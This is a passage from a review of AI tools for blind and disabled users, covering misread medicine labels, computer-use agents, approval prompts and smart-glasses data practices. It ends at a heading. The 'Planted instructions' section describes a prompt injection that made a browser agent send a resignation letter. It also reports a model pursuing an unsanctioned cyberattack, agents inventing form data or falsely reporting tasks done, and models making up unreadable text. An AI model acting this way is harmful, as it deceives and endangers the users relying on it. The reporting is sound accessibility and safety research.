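More frequent use also means more unnoticed errors. Someone who consults the assistant three times as often because it is convenient will get three times as many answers, but also 4.2 unnoticed errors in the time they previously took to use it 100 times. The formula also counts a wrong shirt colour the same as a wrong dose. For medicine labels, it makes more sense to count only the errors that would change what the person takes.

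### Tests on the same pages

Besides the scrambled-word test, two other comparisons from 2026 tested both kinds of system on the same printed material. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typewritten and scanned from poor microfilm. They measured the character error rate (CER), the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct the copy, as a percentage of the true text's length.

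On the median page, the best general model (Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode) had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for DocTR, the best traditional OCR program, and 11.9 per cent for Tesseract. But Qwen did very badly on a few pages, which raised its mean error rate to 11.2 per cent, slightly above DocTR's 10.2 per cent.

The vision-language models also made more worrying errors. They added names to lists of people and replaced one person or country with another, usually where the print was clear. In a patch with no readable text, most of them made up words, despite instructions to mark such places as illegible. Different models made up different words for the same patch.

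Such mistakes barely affect a character error rate. On a 200-character label, reading "5 mg" as "50 mg" adds half a percentage point, the same as reading "tablets" as "tab1ets". A program that copies spelling mistakes faithfully can still get the text wrong. Gardella and colleagues found that DocTR sometimes changed the content through ordinary misreading.

Training may work better than instructions at stopping a model from guessing. In *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), researchers simulated blur, low contrast and covered text on identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. They got a model to invent less text by training it to refuse when it could not read the relevant part.

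*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two OCR programs on old printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic. The OCR program Kraken, in versions trained on similar books, did best in Arabic, with a median character error rate of 3.1 per cent against 10.5 per cent for the best vision-language model. In Greek it tied for first place at 4.1 per cent. Tesseract, which had no such training, did worse than most of the vision-language models in Greek and all of them in Arabic. So being specialised is not enough for a reader to beat a general model, but it can do so if its developers train it on the right material.

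When the vision-language models got a word wrong, they produced another real word more often than the OCR programs did. When the researchers printed text with altered characters, error rates rose more for every vision-language model than for either OCR program. In Greek, the median rise was 13 to 42 percentage points for the models and 3 to 6 for the OCR programs. Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that the models may simply find odd letter sequences hard to read, so rewriting may not account for the whole rise.

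All three comparisons concern printed text, and their sources (archives, classical editions and web pages) are very different from a pill bottle in a kitchen. The studies on objects and navigation tested general assistants but didn't give a dedicated device the same task, so they can't show which would do better.

### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind users often take photographs that are blurred, tilted or missing part of the object. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested four general models on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind users. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98 per cent of products correctly when the photograph had no flaws, 75 per cent when it had a flaw and 69 per cent when it had several. The researchers kept only those flawed photographs in which sighted people could still identify the product. If users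 notice 30 per cent of errors, which is an invented figure, the model would leave 1.4 unnoticed errors per 100 clear photographs and 17.5 per 100 flawed ones. The quality of the photograph therefore affects the number of unnoticed errors far more than the choice between the two devices in the table does.

Bounded reading tools have trouble with the same packages. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of the OrCam and of Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that reads text and describes photographs for blind people. Both read every word of printed material such as magazines, but only 13 per cent of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. That is a very poor result, but a listener who hears only one word in eight can tell that something is missing.

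Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also ran a two-week diary study of a general model in late 2024. Twenty blind and low-vision people used an app that described their photographs with OpenAI's GPT-4o and then answered questions about them. All had used such apps before. They made 551 entries, and about 92 per cent of the initial descriptions contained nothing false. In the team's earlier diary study of an older captioning model, only 32 per cent of descriptions matched what a person would say. The two studies used different photographs and somewhat different scoring, but a gap that large almost certainly reflects real progress.

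The app was much less reliable once people asked questions. Of 549 questions that the photograph could answer, it answered 57 per cent correctly, gave at least some false information for 22 per cent and declined to answer 11 per cent. Most of the remaining answers were correct but incomplete. Text was the worst category, with false information in 54 of 156 answers (35 per cent). The errors included wrong addresses, wrong cooking times and a medicine dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. About a third of the answers about an object's location were also wrong, though people asked only about 20 such questions. Part of the drop in reliability comes from the questions being harder than the opening descriptions, which were only one sentence long. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but they will still state the remaining ones confidently.

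### Who reports being harmed

In 2025 the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 adults in the United States, 1,070 of whom had disabilities. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) in *Innovation for Access* analysed the answers of 622 people who used AI to describe images or read text and 842 who used automatic captions. The table shows how many said that an AI mistake had hurt them or affected them negatively.

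| Type of AI | Group | Users | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Blind and low-vision | 290 | 61 (21%) |
| Descriptions | Sighted, with or without other disabilities | 332 | 29 (9%) |
| Captions | Deaf and hard-of-hearing | 54 | 13 (24%) |
| Captions | Hearing, with other disabilities | 473 | 57 (12%) |
| Captions | Nondisabled | 315 | 14 (4%) |

Hanuschock and Silverman give 15 per cent for hearing people with other disabilities, but 57 out of 473 is 12 per cent. The figure for deaf and hard-of-hearing users comes from only 54 people, so even if the sample were random, the true value could be anywhere from about 15 to 37 per cent.

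One respondent asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin cream and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The respondent caught the error because a cream does not come in tablets, and has stopped using AI for this purpose. A wrong number of daily applications would have sounded plausible. Another respondent used AI to read tax forms that did not work with a screen reader, and found serious mistakes only by checking with a person.

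Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users report more harm because they cannot check a description by looking and because they use descriptions for more important things, such as medical and financial papers. A third possible reason is that blind users use descriptions more often. In the survey, 51 per cent of blind and low-vision users relied on AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9 per cent of sighted users. Daily users would run into more errors even if both groups noticed the same share of them. The survey did not measure harm per use, so it can't separate these explanations.

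Despite blind people's experience of harm, disabled users of descriptions were more likely than nondisabled users to call them mostly accurate (59 per cent against 52 per cent). For captions, the reverse was true (50 per cent against 59 per cent). Most caption users (64 per cent) thought human-made captions were better than automatic ones, while 22 per cent thought them equally good and 14 per cent preferred automatic captions. The preference for human-made captions was slightly more common among disabled users (67 per cent) than nondisabled users (60 per cent).

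A single-purpose tool can make errors that its user doesn't notice. Captioning errors, for example, can look like ordinary text. Captions gave one person the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. Another respondent wrote that one skipped word "almost killed my dog". People also reported trouble with accents, technical terms, background noise and the synthetic voices of speech-generating devices, so the captions one person relies on may fail to transcribe the device another person uses to speak.

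These figures include only what people remembered and chose to report, so they leave out errors that users never discovered. The survey also grouped together all AI that turns pictures into text, from simple text readers to chatbots, so it does not show whether single-purpose or general tools caused more harm.

### How users check

The share of errors that users notice is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind people who used a prototype object recogniser on drinks cans, crisp packets and tins of food noticed only about half of its errors, even when they could try again. When a recogniser confuses one tin with another, nothing in its output shows the user that it is wrong, so the 80 per cent in the invented example is too high for this kind of bounded tool.

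In the GPT-4o diary study, participants gave one of the two lowest trust ratings in only 26 of the 446 entries that they rated, though 122 answers across the whole study contained false information. This suggests that many errors went unnoticed, but the comparison is loose because a person can notice an error and still trust the app. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that low ratings typically came when participants acted on an answer at once or asked a sighted person. One participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould on it. The app answered that it had none, but a friend nearby saw the mould.

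Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI, and more than half said they rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person. Thirty-nine of them relied mostly or almost always on AI to read medicine labels. Yet about half preferred human help when safety mattered most.

Privacy partly explains why people ask an AI tool first. In the American Foundation for the Blind survey, 60 per cent of description users would rather have AI than a person read sensitive papers, provided the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If the tool shared them with a technology company, only 17 per cent of disabled users and 28 per cent of nondisabled users still preferred it. People may be least willing to ask a neighbour to check a bank statement or a pregnancy test, even though that may be the most reliable check.

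People catch more errors when they already know something about the subject. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision users of generative AI, one of whom spotted a false measurement because of their own expertise. The interviewees relied on people they trusted for medical, financial and navigation tasks and used AI for less important ones. Dey and colleagues point out that this strategy is weak because users have to judge in advance which tasks will matter. In Garg and colleagues' survey, one respondent reported that an AI tool had identified a tin of pears as peaches. The opposite mistake could have been dangerous because her husband is allergic to peaches, but asking what fruit is in a tin does not sound like a medical question.

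*Finding the Signal in the Noise* (Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 blind people who used generative AI and online forums to solve computer problems. The AI tools gave them invented information, contradictory suggestions and instructions such as "click the green button", which a screen reader user cannot follow, so they had to spend more effort verifying the answers.

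### Asking again

Users can question a general assistant, which gives them a check that a plain OCR reader lacks. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 418 exchanges between 11 blind people and Be My AI, some in a laboratory and most in daily life over ten days. The researchers taught participants ways to steer the answers, such as asking for less detail or explaining that they only wanted to find the soup. Participants used some of these but mostly just asked questions. When the information they needed was missing from the photograph or unreadable, taking more photographs solved the problem in 66 per cent of cases. One woman went back and forth with the app ten times before it found the salad dressing in her refrigerator.

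More photographs help when information is missing, but when it is false, the user has to suspect the error before asking again. A participant who heard that a bag of salad expired in February 2024 knew that it couldn't be that old. Others accepted false readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, where they had nothing to compare the answer with. The GPT-4o diary study provides quantitative evidence of the same problem, because its false answers, including the wrong doses, were replies to follow-up questions. People often asked those questions because they wanted a label read word for word, which OCR does by default.

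Knowing what to ask also helps a user catch errors. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), researchers asked a model about the area near a landmark in a picture to find out whether it had overlooked an object or mistaken it for something else. They could do that because they had seen the picture. A blind user who doesn't know there is a warning on the back of a box has no reason to ask about it.

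Advice on aiming the camera gets mixed reviews. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 47 people commented on Be My AI's feedback about photographs, and 26 of them had found it useful. Others said that it told them a photograph was unclear without explaining how to take a better one. Camera guidance does not require a chatbot, since Seeing AI uses beeps to guide people towards a barcode. However, only 14 people praised the beeps, and 27 had mixed or negative experiences.

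People seem to catch more errors by comparing several answers than by questioning one. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025), 15 blind and low-vision people had up to four minutes to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of difficult images. They flagged 0.53 claims per image when given a single description and 2.62 when given a summary of where nine descriptions from three models agreed and disagreed. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability was 5.8 out of 7 with the single description and 3.9 with the summary.

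Some of that increase was inevitable because nine descriptions contain more claims than one. But most of the extra flags were justified. Correct flags of false or unverifiable claims rose from 18 with the single descriptions to 91 with the summaries, while mistaken flags rose from 5 to 13. With a single description, participants' most common reason for suspicion was a lack of detail, which is an unreliable sign of error because a false answer can be as detailed as a true one.

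An OCR reader could supply one of the answers to compare. Gardella and colleagues saw signs that OCR software and vision-language models fail in different places, and they suggest combining the two, though they have not yet tested this. A person who owns both kinds of device can already compare their readings. If the assistant reads a dose as 50 mg and the OCR reader gives 5 mg, the person knows not to take the tablet yet, even without knowing which reading is right.

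## What is gained and risked when an assistant acts for its user?

An online shop can be hard to use without sight even when every button has a label. A screen reader presents the page as one long sequence, so a blind shopper has to step through menus and filters that a sighted shopper skips at a glance. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on a Windows computer. The sighted group averaged 92 seconds per task and completed 99 per cent of the tasks; the blind and low-vision group averaged 211 seconds and completed 85 per cent. One member of the blind and low-vision group needed 479 actions and nearly 12 minutes to log in to a shop's website and change a profile.

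Other people can see the page but cannot operate it. *Imagine, Interact* (2026) lists mice, remote controls and touchscreens among the devices that can be barriers for people with impaired upper-body movement. Speech, the obvious substitute, does not suit everyone. *AdaptType* (2026), a study of text entry in virtual reality, included a participant with a voice impairment who found the voice-only method more demanding than any other. Voice also worked less well for correcting errors than for dictating.

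A computer-use agent promises to help both groups, because the user only has to state a goal.

### A purchase, step by step

Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, studied agents that work inside a web browser. One of their examples is a request to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to a shopping cart. The agent handles it in a loop:

1. It takes a screenshot and reads the page's underlying code, drops the invisible parts, and gives each button, link and text box a number.
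2. It sends all this to an AI model, along with the request and a list of what it has done so far.
3. The model chooses one action, such as typing "sparkling water" into the search box, and the agent performs it.
4. The page changes, so the agent looks again. It sorts the results by price, selects the first one and adds it to the cart.
5. When the model judges that the request is complete, the agent reports that it has finished.

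A screen reader would stop at step 3. It can read out every price and press whichever button its user selects, but it never selects a button itself. An OCR reader would stop earlier, because it can only read the text on the screen.

Some AI software does more than a screen reader but still leaves the clicking to the user. *Task Mode* (2025) describes a browser extension that filters a page to suit the user's task. Six screen reader users took an average of 102 seconds with it, down from 211. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Struggle to Success*, tested AskEase, an assistant that gives screen reader users step-by-step instructions. Twelve people completed an average of 1.5 out of two unfamiliar tasks with AskEase, and 0.5 with the tools they would otherwise have used. For eight of them, those tools included general chatbots, so a purpose-built guide seems to have helped them more.

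Blind users can therefore get part of the benefit of an agent by following good instructions, without letting software act for them. Such instructions are much less useful to someone who cannot click.

### How often agents finish the job

Before building their own agent, Peng and colleagues had four blind or low-vision people use an existing one for a week. The participants gave it 576 feasible tasks on 40 websites and other online services. It reported finishing 484 of them, and the researchers then checked those 484.

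| What had actually happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task correctly | 189 (39%) |
| The agent made a clear mistake | 113 (23%) |
| The request left out something the agent needed to know | 107 (22%) |
| Several options fitted the request and the agent picked one | 75 (15%) |

The last row is debatable, since a person who asks for the cheapest water and gets it has arguably got what they wanted. But three flavours cost the same, and some had better ratings. Participants interviewed afterwards had been unaware of the other options in 95 per cent of such cases, although the interviews covered only six tasks per person.

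The same participants still found the agent useful, even though an agent can give its user a false report. They completed 40 per cent of tasks with the agent, compared with 25 per cent with a screen reader alone, and took 42 seconds per task instead of 217.

Desktop programs produced similar problems. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, built a screen-reader-friendly way to command an agent and review its actions. Eight blind people used it for three weeks and issued 1,258 commands in 12 applications. The underlying model, GPT-5, fully completed 52.5 per cent of the commands and partly completed another 34 per cent. It did well when a command matched one visible control, such as inserting a comment, and worse when it had to search menus or keep track of several requirements.

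Many of the failures came late in a task. When asked for Arial in size 14, the agent sometimes changed the font but not the size. When saving a document as a PDF, it chose the right format but never pressed the Save button. In one Excel task, it failed to detect that it had finished and kept adding sheets. A half-finished task can be worse than an outright failure for someone who can't see the screen, because they have to find out what changed before they can repair it.

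The success rate covers only tasks that people were willing to hand over. Some participants avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some gave up on types of task that had already failed.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 60 tasks they gave their human participants. It completed 78 per cent and took 325 seconds on average, making it slower and less reliable than the blind and low-vision group. It also tended to omit the final confirming step, whereas blind participants listened for words such as "Saved" or "Submitted". Its success rate fell to 42 per cent when the researchers restricted it to the keyboard, as most screen reader users are in practice, and to 28 per cent with a magnified screen. These restrictions matter for sharing control because a sighted person can watch the agent's pointer and take over, but a blind person gets little feedback,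 and the agent moves through the page differently from how they would.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents complete much longer tasks, so the completion rates are out of date. But a better model does not necessarily tell its user more. In May 2026, Colazzo and Anzillotti watched a computer engineer with very low vision use Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, by voice (*"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, 2026). Comet filled in a form on a government website with invented data without asking him to confirm it. On a shopping site, it chose a product option without mentioning that there was a choice. During a long silence, he knew it was still working only because he could just make out a coloured animation on the screen. He liked the conversational style and remained optimistic about such browsers, but one technically expert user's experience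 is weak evidence of how others would fare.

There seems to be no comparable study of computer-use agents with people who have motor disabilities. The nearest evidence is about robots. *VoiceGuard* (2026) describes a robot arm for wheelchairs whose language model can call only a fixed set of functions. The user can stop the arm at any point by voice. This is a sensible safeguard for people whose speech the software recognises, but the participant who struggled with voice input in *AdaptType* might need a different stop control.

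### The case for "accessibility alignment"

In AI safety, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue what people intend. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment* that developers should treat access for blind and visually impaired people as part of alignment. They believe that neither larger models nor a better interface added afterwards will make agents safe for these users.

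They trace the problem to three assumptions in the design of ordinary agents: that users can check the output, recover from mistakes, and see the same scene as the agent. When these assumptions fail, an agent can be wrong without the user noticing. It can also act when it should ask, or talk so much that it distracts someone who is listening for traffic.

Hu and colleagues reviewed 417 publications from 2012 to 2025 and extracted 778 examples of tasks that blind people need help with. Reading and text access accounted for 293, and mobility and safety for 253. The examples are useful evidence of what researchers have thought worth working on, but weak evidence that agents fail, because they describe needs without recording whether any agent met them. The paper's evidence of failures comes from a few earlier studies, including one in which ChatGPT's live video was less reliable in moving scenes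 than in still ones.

The paper asks designers to define an agent's task, and the conditions in which the agent must not attempt it, before they build the agent. At this stage, they should also list unacceptable failures, plan how the agent will communicate without visuals, decide which signs of uncertainty will make it pause or decline, and limit what data it collects and how much it may do unasked. After release, they should record near misses, test each update against known dangerous cases, and be able to reverse an update that makes the agent less safe.

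If the dose on a medicine label is blurred, the agent should ask for another photograph, and if the dose is still unclear, it should refer the user to a pharmacist. Testers should measure the agent's overall accuracy, how often it invents a dose, and how often it declines to give one when it should. An agent giving walking directions should never tell someone to cross a road when it cannot assess the crossing.

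Hu and colleagues reject the objection that better general agents will solve these problems anyway. They argue that an agent can become more capable while remaining unreliable for people who can't detect its errors, and that greater confidence may make matters worse. The field study by Peng and colleagues suggests that each side is partly right. Better models should reduce the 113 clear mistakes. But in many of the other 182 cases the agent needed to ask what the person preferred, such as which flavour of water, and more skill at clicking wouldn't change that.

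Sighted customers also want agents to ask sensible questions, so developers have a commercial reason to improve this without thinking about access. They have less reason to make the questions work without a screen, or to set the threshold for asking to suit someone who cannot check the result. The argument for a separate design goal is most convincing for these two needs. The paper counts needless questions as a failure too, but it does not explain how to balance caution against usefulness.

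### Planted instructions

Prompt injection becomes more dangerous when the same system reads text from strangers and has permission to act. A rough way to see this is to multiply three quantities:

expected harm = hostile texts read × chance that each one misleads the system × damage its permissions allow

An agent that reads nothing from outside has almost no exposure to planted text, and one without permissions can do little damage directly. A browser agent with access to email has high exposure and can do a lot of direct damage. People who use an agent for most of their browsing increase its exposure further, because they send it to more pages than occasional users do.

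eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration by OpenAI, which makes the Atlas browser. An automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent later scanned the inbox for a routine task, and should have drafted an out-of-office reply. Instead it followed the hidden instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

OpenAI trained its next update against such attacks. But a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its user, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

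Attackers can make the text invisible, for example by using white letters on a white background. A sighted person may miss it, but a screen reader may read it aloud because it is still in the page's code. A blind person reading the page themselves could therefore notice something odd, but they lose that chance when an agent reads the page for them.

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack on other people's software. The test was unrelated to access and ran with cyber safeguards off. The UK AI Security Institute examined the attack in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

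### Approval prompts

The usual protection against unwanted actions is to make the agent ask first. Most people seem to want this. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports that general users chose to verify the AI's work in 59 per cent of 392 trials and handed the task over completely in only 12 per cent. Even when users rated their trust as high, they kept some control 79 per cent of the time. A blind participant in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

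An approval prompt works only if the user notices it, understands what they are approving, and can answer. A blind user won't notice a silent pop-up. A screen reader can read out "Add this item to your cart?", but that prompt doesn't tell the user that two other flavours are available at the same price. A person with a motor disability may understand the prompt but be unable to reach the "no" button before the prompt times out.

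OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent, illustrates the second problem. It ran a browser on a remote computer and showed the user a stream of images, which a screen reader cannot explore. Blind participants told Peng and colleagues that giving instructions was easy but checking the outcome was difficult. In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2026), 12 visually impaired people shopped with Operator by voice. They could compare at most about three products by ear. They also repeatedly asked Operator to double-check items before adding them to the cart, which meant relying on the same system for both checks.

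This weakness also affects defences against prompt injection. If hostile text has misled the model, the model's account of what it is about to do may be misleading too. A safer confirmation prompt would take the recipient, amount and full message directly from the pending action and let the user read them with their own screen reader.

Peng and colleagues built Morae to find out whether an agent could ask its user questions at the right moments. At each step, Morae checks whether the request is incomplete or several options fit. If so, it gathers enough detail for an informed choice, then pauses and presents the options as labelled controls that a screen reader can use. It also plays different sounds when it clicks, types or needs an answer.

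In a test of 256 tasks, half of which required a pause, Morae and Operator had similar overall success rates (55 and 53 per cent). Morae did better than Operator when a pause was necessary (66 per cent against 51) and worse when it was not (45 against 56). About two in five of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or badly timed, and it missed three in ten of the pauses it should have made. Answering a needless question takes a switch user far more time than it takes a blind person.

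All ten blind or low-vision people who tried Morae preferred it to Operator. They completed more tasks with it, but each task took longer, at 129 seconds instead of 87. One was happy to let the agent continue on its own and suggested letting users set how often it pauses.

### Making a choice or losing it

An agent can restore a choice that an inaccessible website had removed. Someone who used to ask a relative to shop for them can shop in private and change their mind without apologising. But the agent may choose the product for them, much as the relative did, and mention fewer of the alternatives.

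Peng and colleagues tried to measure this by the variety in people's selections, using entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of selections for each option. Entropy is zero if everyone gets the same thing and rises as selections spread out. It was 0.22 with the original agent, 0.86 with Operator and 1.58 with Morae. Random selection would also produce variety, so variety alone does not prove that people got what they wanted. But with Morae, participants also made more choices that matched their stated preferences, about four on average, compared with three with Operator and two with the original agent.

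Some people want the agent to help them do a task themselves instead of finishing it for them. Participants in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues wanted it to explain where they were on the screen, help them out of a difficulty, or teach them a procedure so that they could do it alone next time. A system that always takes over would leave them as dependent on it as before.

With brain-computer interfaces, it can be hard to tell whether the user has made a choice. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) suggests that an agent could make everyday tasks easier for people with motor impairments by using their brain activity to infer what they want. The agent might also start a movement before the person had consciously decided to make it. An approval prompt would then need a way to distinguish a decision from a passing thought.

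### Whose words?

The problem of control is most personal with speech-generating devices, because the software speaks as the user. Composing a message is slow. In a hypothetical example, someone who types ten words a minute needs 72 seconds to write a 12-word reply, and by then the conversation has probably moved on. If the device can build the sentence from three typed words, and the user spends five seconds checking it, the reply takes 23 seconds.

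A faster reply may let the person join a conversation that would otherwise go on without them. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) treats this as part of agency, along with keeping authorship and remaining recognisable as oneself. These aims conflict in live conversation, because full control over the wording takes time. The paper discusses earlier research which found that AI writing assistance can shift a text's meaning towards more conventional views and flatten its style. A device that turns "dinner awful" into "dinner wasn't quite to my taste" has changed what the speaker said, even if the speaker accepts the wording to keep up.

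People can adopt other people's words without giving up authorship, but this depends on having a workable way to say something else, as well as on who selected the words. A politician delivering a speechwriter's lines can read the draft beforehand, and someone signing a greetings card can pick another card. Someone choosing between three suggested replies while a friend waits has less opportunity to reject all three.

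One possible remedy is to train the model on the speaker's own language. *I, Robot?* (2025) is a speech-device user's account of a model trained on their past speech to gain speed without losing personal style. It cites a consultation in which users and practitioners worried that AI would make users sound alike and attribute words to the wrong author. Personal training addresses the first worry but could aggravate the second, because listeners will find it harder to tell when a convincing imitation says something the user did not mean. A model trained on past speech also may not suit someone whose opinions or relationships have changed.

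Telling listeners which words came from AI would help them attribute those words correctly, but it could harm the speaker. *Why So Serious?* (2024) reports earlier findings that speech-device users fear listeners will take AI-generated replies as a sign that they are unable to communicate or unwilling to make the effort.

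## How do access devices acquire functions their users did not choose?

Some functions that software updates add to camera glasses affect the owner and also the people in front of the camera, who did not choose the glasses.

### Improvement or creep

Scholars of law and surveillance call capability creep "function creep". Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in a data-processing system's proper function, which is therefore open to dispute. Each step looks like ordinary development, but the system ends up doing something of a different kind, to which the people it affects could reasonably object if they noticed. Koops explains that by calling such a change "creep" and not "innovation", critics draw attention to a jump in what looks like steady development, and so start a debate that the gradual change would have avoided.

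One test for a device update is whether it changes the device's purpose, the people it affects or the use of their data. Making the microphone clearer for phone calls changes none of these, so it is an ordinary improvement. If the microphone starts recording colleagues' conversations to write the wearer a daily summary, all three have changed.

In an essay for the AI Now Institute, the artist and researcher Arif Kornweitz argues that function creep, in which a system takes on new uses, is normal for algorithmic systems rather than an exception, because designers build them to serve many functions. The essay gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds and ends up tracking their attendance.

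The objection is a good one for general assistants, which have no fixed range of functions to creep beyond. It makes more sense to compare a new function with the reason a particular person adopted the device. Someone who bought the glasses for music and someone who bought them to read post may disagree about whether the same update is function creep, and both can be right. Bystanders need separate consideration because they did not choose to adopt the device.

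### Why functions accumulate

A camera built into glasses for taking holiday photographs can also be used to read a menu, describe a street or detect a face. Each new use needs only new software, which the maker can deliver long after the sale because, as *Purpose and Function Creep by Design* (2013) points out, networked devices can be controlled from a distance.

A company that sells many devices can add a function at little cost per device. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. If a new function cost $10 million to develop (an invented figure), that would be about $1.40 per pair. A specialist firm with 50,000 customers would have to recover $200 from each. The low cost per pair is also why mainstream glasses gain useful access functions so quickly.

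How many people get a new function depends on its default setting. In 2025 Meta added longer descriptions of the wearer's surroundings to its smart glasses, but only for wearers who switched them on in the app's settings, according to Engadget's *Meta's smart glasses will soon provide detailed information regarding visual stimuli*. When a function is on by default, people have to find out about it before they can turn it off, and a blind owner can do both only if the announcement and the settings menu work with a screen reader.

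### Ray-Ban Meta from 2021 to 2026

Meta's first smart glasses went on sale on 9 September 2021. They took photographs and videos of up to 30 seconds, played music and handled phone calls, according to Meta's *Introducing Ray-Ban Stories* (2021). The redesigned Ray-Ban Meta followed on 17 October 2023 with a voice assistant, which was at first available only as a trial in the United States. Meta promised in *Ray-Ban* (2023) that wearers would later be able to show the assistant things through the camera.

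Meta kept that promise by updating glasses that people already owned. It began testing questions about images in December 2023, and Meta's *Smart(er) Glasses* later announced the feature for every pair in the United States and Canada. A Meta executive's post, reproduced by Social Media Today, dates the wider release to 23 April 2024. Meta presented the feature as a way to translate French menus and write captions. None of its three announcements mentions blind people, many of whom now rely on the feature.

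| Date | What changed | What it meant for data |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Maximum video length rose from 30 to 60 seconds | Longer recordings, used as before |
| October 2023 | Voice assistant | Spoken questions go to Meta |
| December 2023 (trial), April 2024 | Questions about what the camera sees | Photographs go to Meta for analysis |
| September 2024 | Be My Eyes link announced | Live video goes to a volunteer |
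| Late 2024 (trial) | "Live AI" | Video goes to the assistant throughout a session |
| April 2025 | Camera questions stay on unless the owner turns off the wake phrase | Owners can no longer opt out of voice storage |
| May 2025 | Optional detailed descriptions | Same photographs, longer answers |
| January to June 2026 | Unused face-recognition code in the app | If activated, faces become biometric data |

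The longer videos and detailed descriptions were improvements. The ability to ask questions about images was creep for anyone who had bought the glasses as a camera. It gave the camera a new purpose, and a photograph that would once have stayed on the owner's phone now probably had to go to the cloud, as Android Central's *The Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses just got a big AI update* noted during the trial. Asking about images was also the most valuable change in the table for blind people, so creep can't simply mean a change for the worse.

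The link to Be My Eyes, announced on 25 September 2024 (Be My Eyes, 2024), brought new people into the wearer's private life, but only when the wearer invited them. The wearer must install the Be My Eyes app, log in as someone who needs visual assistance and connect it to Meta's app, according to Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses*. Chancey Fleet, a blind technology educator who tested the link, told Be My Eyes that a volunteer's help in a crowded airport made it much easier to manage a guide dog and luggage. Williams (2025) wrote in *How We're Advancing Accessibility at Meta* that the service was due by the end of May 2025 in all 18 countries where the assistant worked. Be My Eyes later added calls to trained staff at companies such as Tesco, Amtrak and Hilton.

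Other additions moved the glasses towards acting by themselves. In September 2024 Meta announced that they would be able to call a phone number printed on a flyer. Meta said it eventually wanted the live AI assistant to make suggestions before the wearer asked. That could help a blind person who doesn't know what to ask about, but the assistant, rather than the wearer, would then decide what deserved attention.

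### Who sees the pictures

At the 2023 launch, Meta told buyers that they could choose whether to share additional data. The terms became less generous as the assistant gained functions. In October 2024, Meta confirmed to the news site TechCrunch that it could train its AI on any image that wearers in the United States and Canada asked the assistant about. Photographs they took without involving the assistant were exempt. In April 2025, Meta notified owners of the two changes in the table. Owners could no longer stop Meta from storing their voice recordings, though they could still delete them afterwards.

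Blind and sighted owners have the same right to refuse these terms, but blind owners give up much more by doing so. A sighted owner who stops asking about images still has a camera and headphones, while a blind owner loses the label reader. Blind people also have less control over what they send, because they can't look at a photograph before it leaves the phone. Someone asking about a shampoo bottle may not realise that the bathroom mirror is in the frame.

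Both people and software may see these images. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contract workers in Nairobi were labelling footage from the glasses to improve Meta's AI. The workers said they had seen bank cards and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. They said the software meant to blur faces sometimes failed. Meta acknowledged that contractors sometimes review what people share with its assistant, and said it filters the material to protect privacy.

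Buyers sued Meta in federal court in California, alleging that it advertised the glasses as private and under the owner's control without making clear that people review footage. Meta agrees that human review happens. The descriptions of intimate footage come from workers who spoke to journalists, and the claim that Meta deceived its customers is still an allegation. The related cases have been consolidated, which puts them before one judge but does not decide their merits.

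Reviewers do have a legitimate use. A person who compares the photograph with the answer might catch an error that a blind user misses, such as an assistant reading 5 mg as 50 mg. But a company can ask permission for this, and it could recruit volunteers who know that strangers will look at their pictures. Blind users have told researchers that they are far less willing to use AI for sensitive documents if a technology company receives the images, so better disclosure would probably change what they photograph.

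### The Name Tag plan

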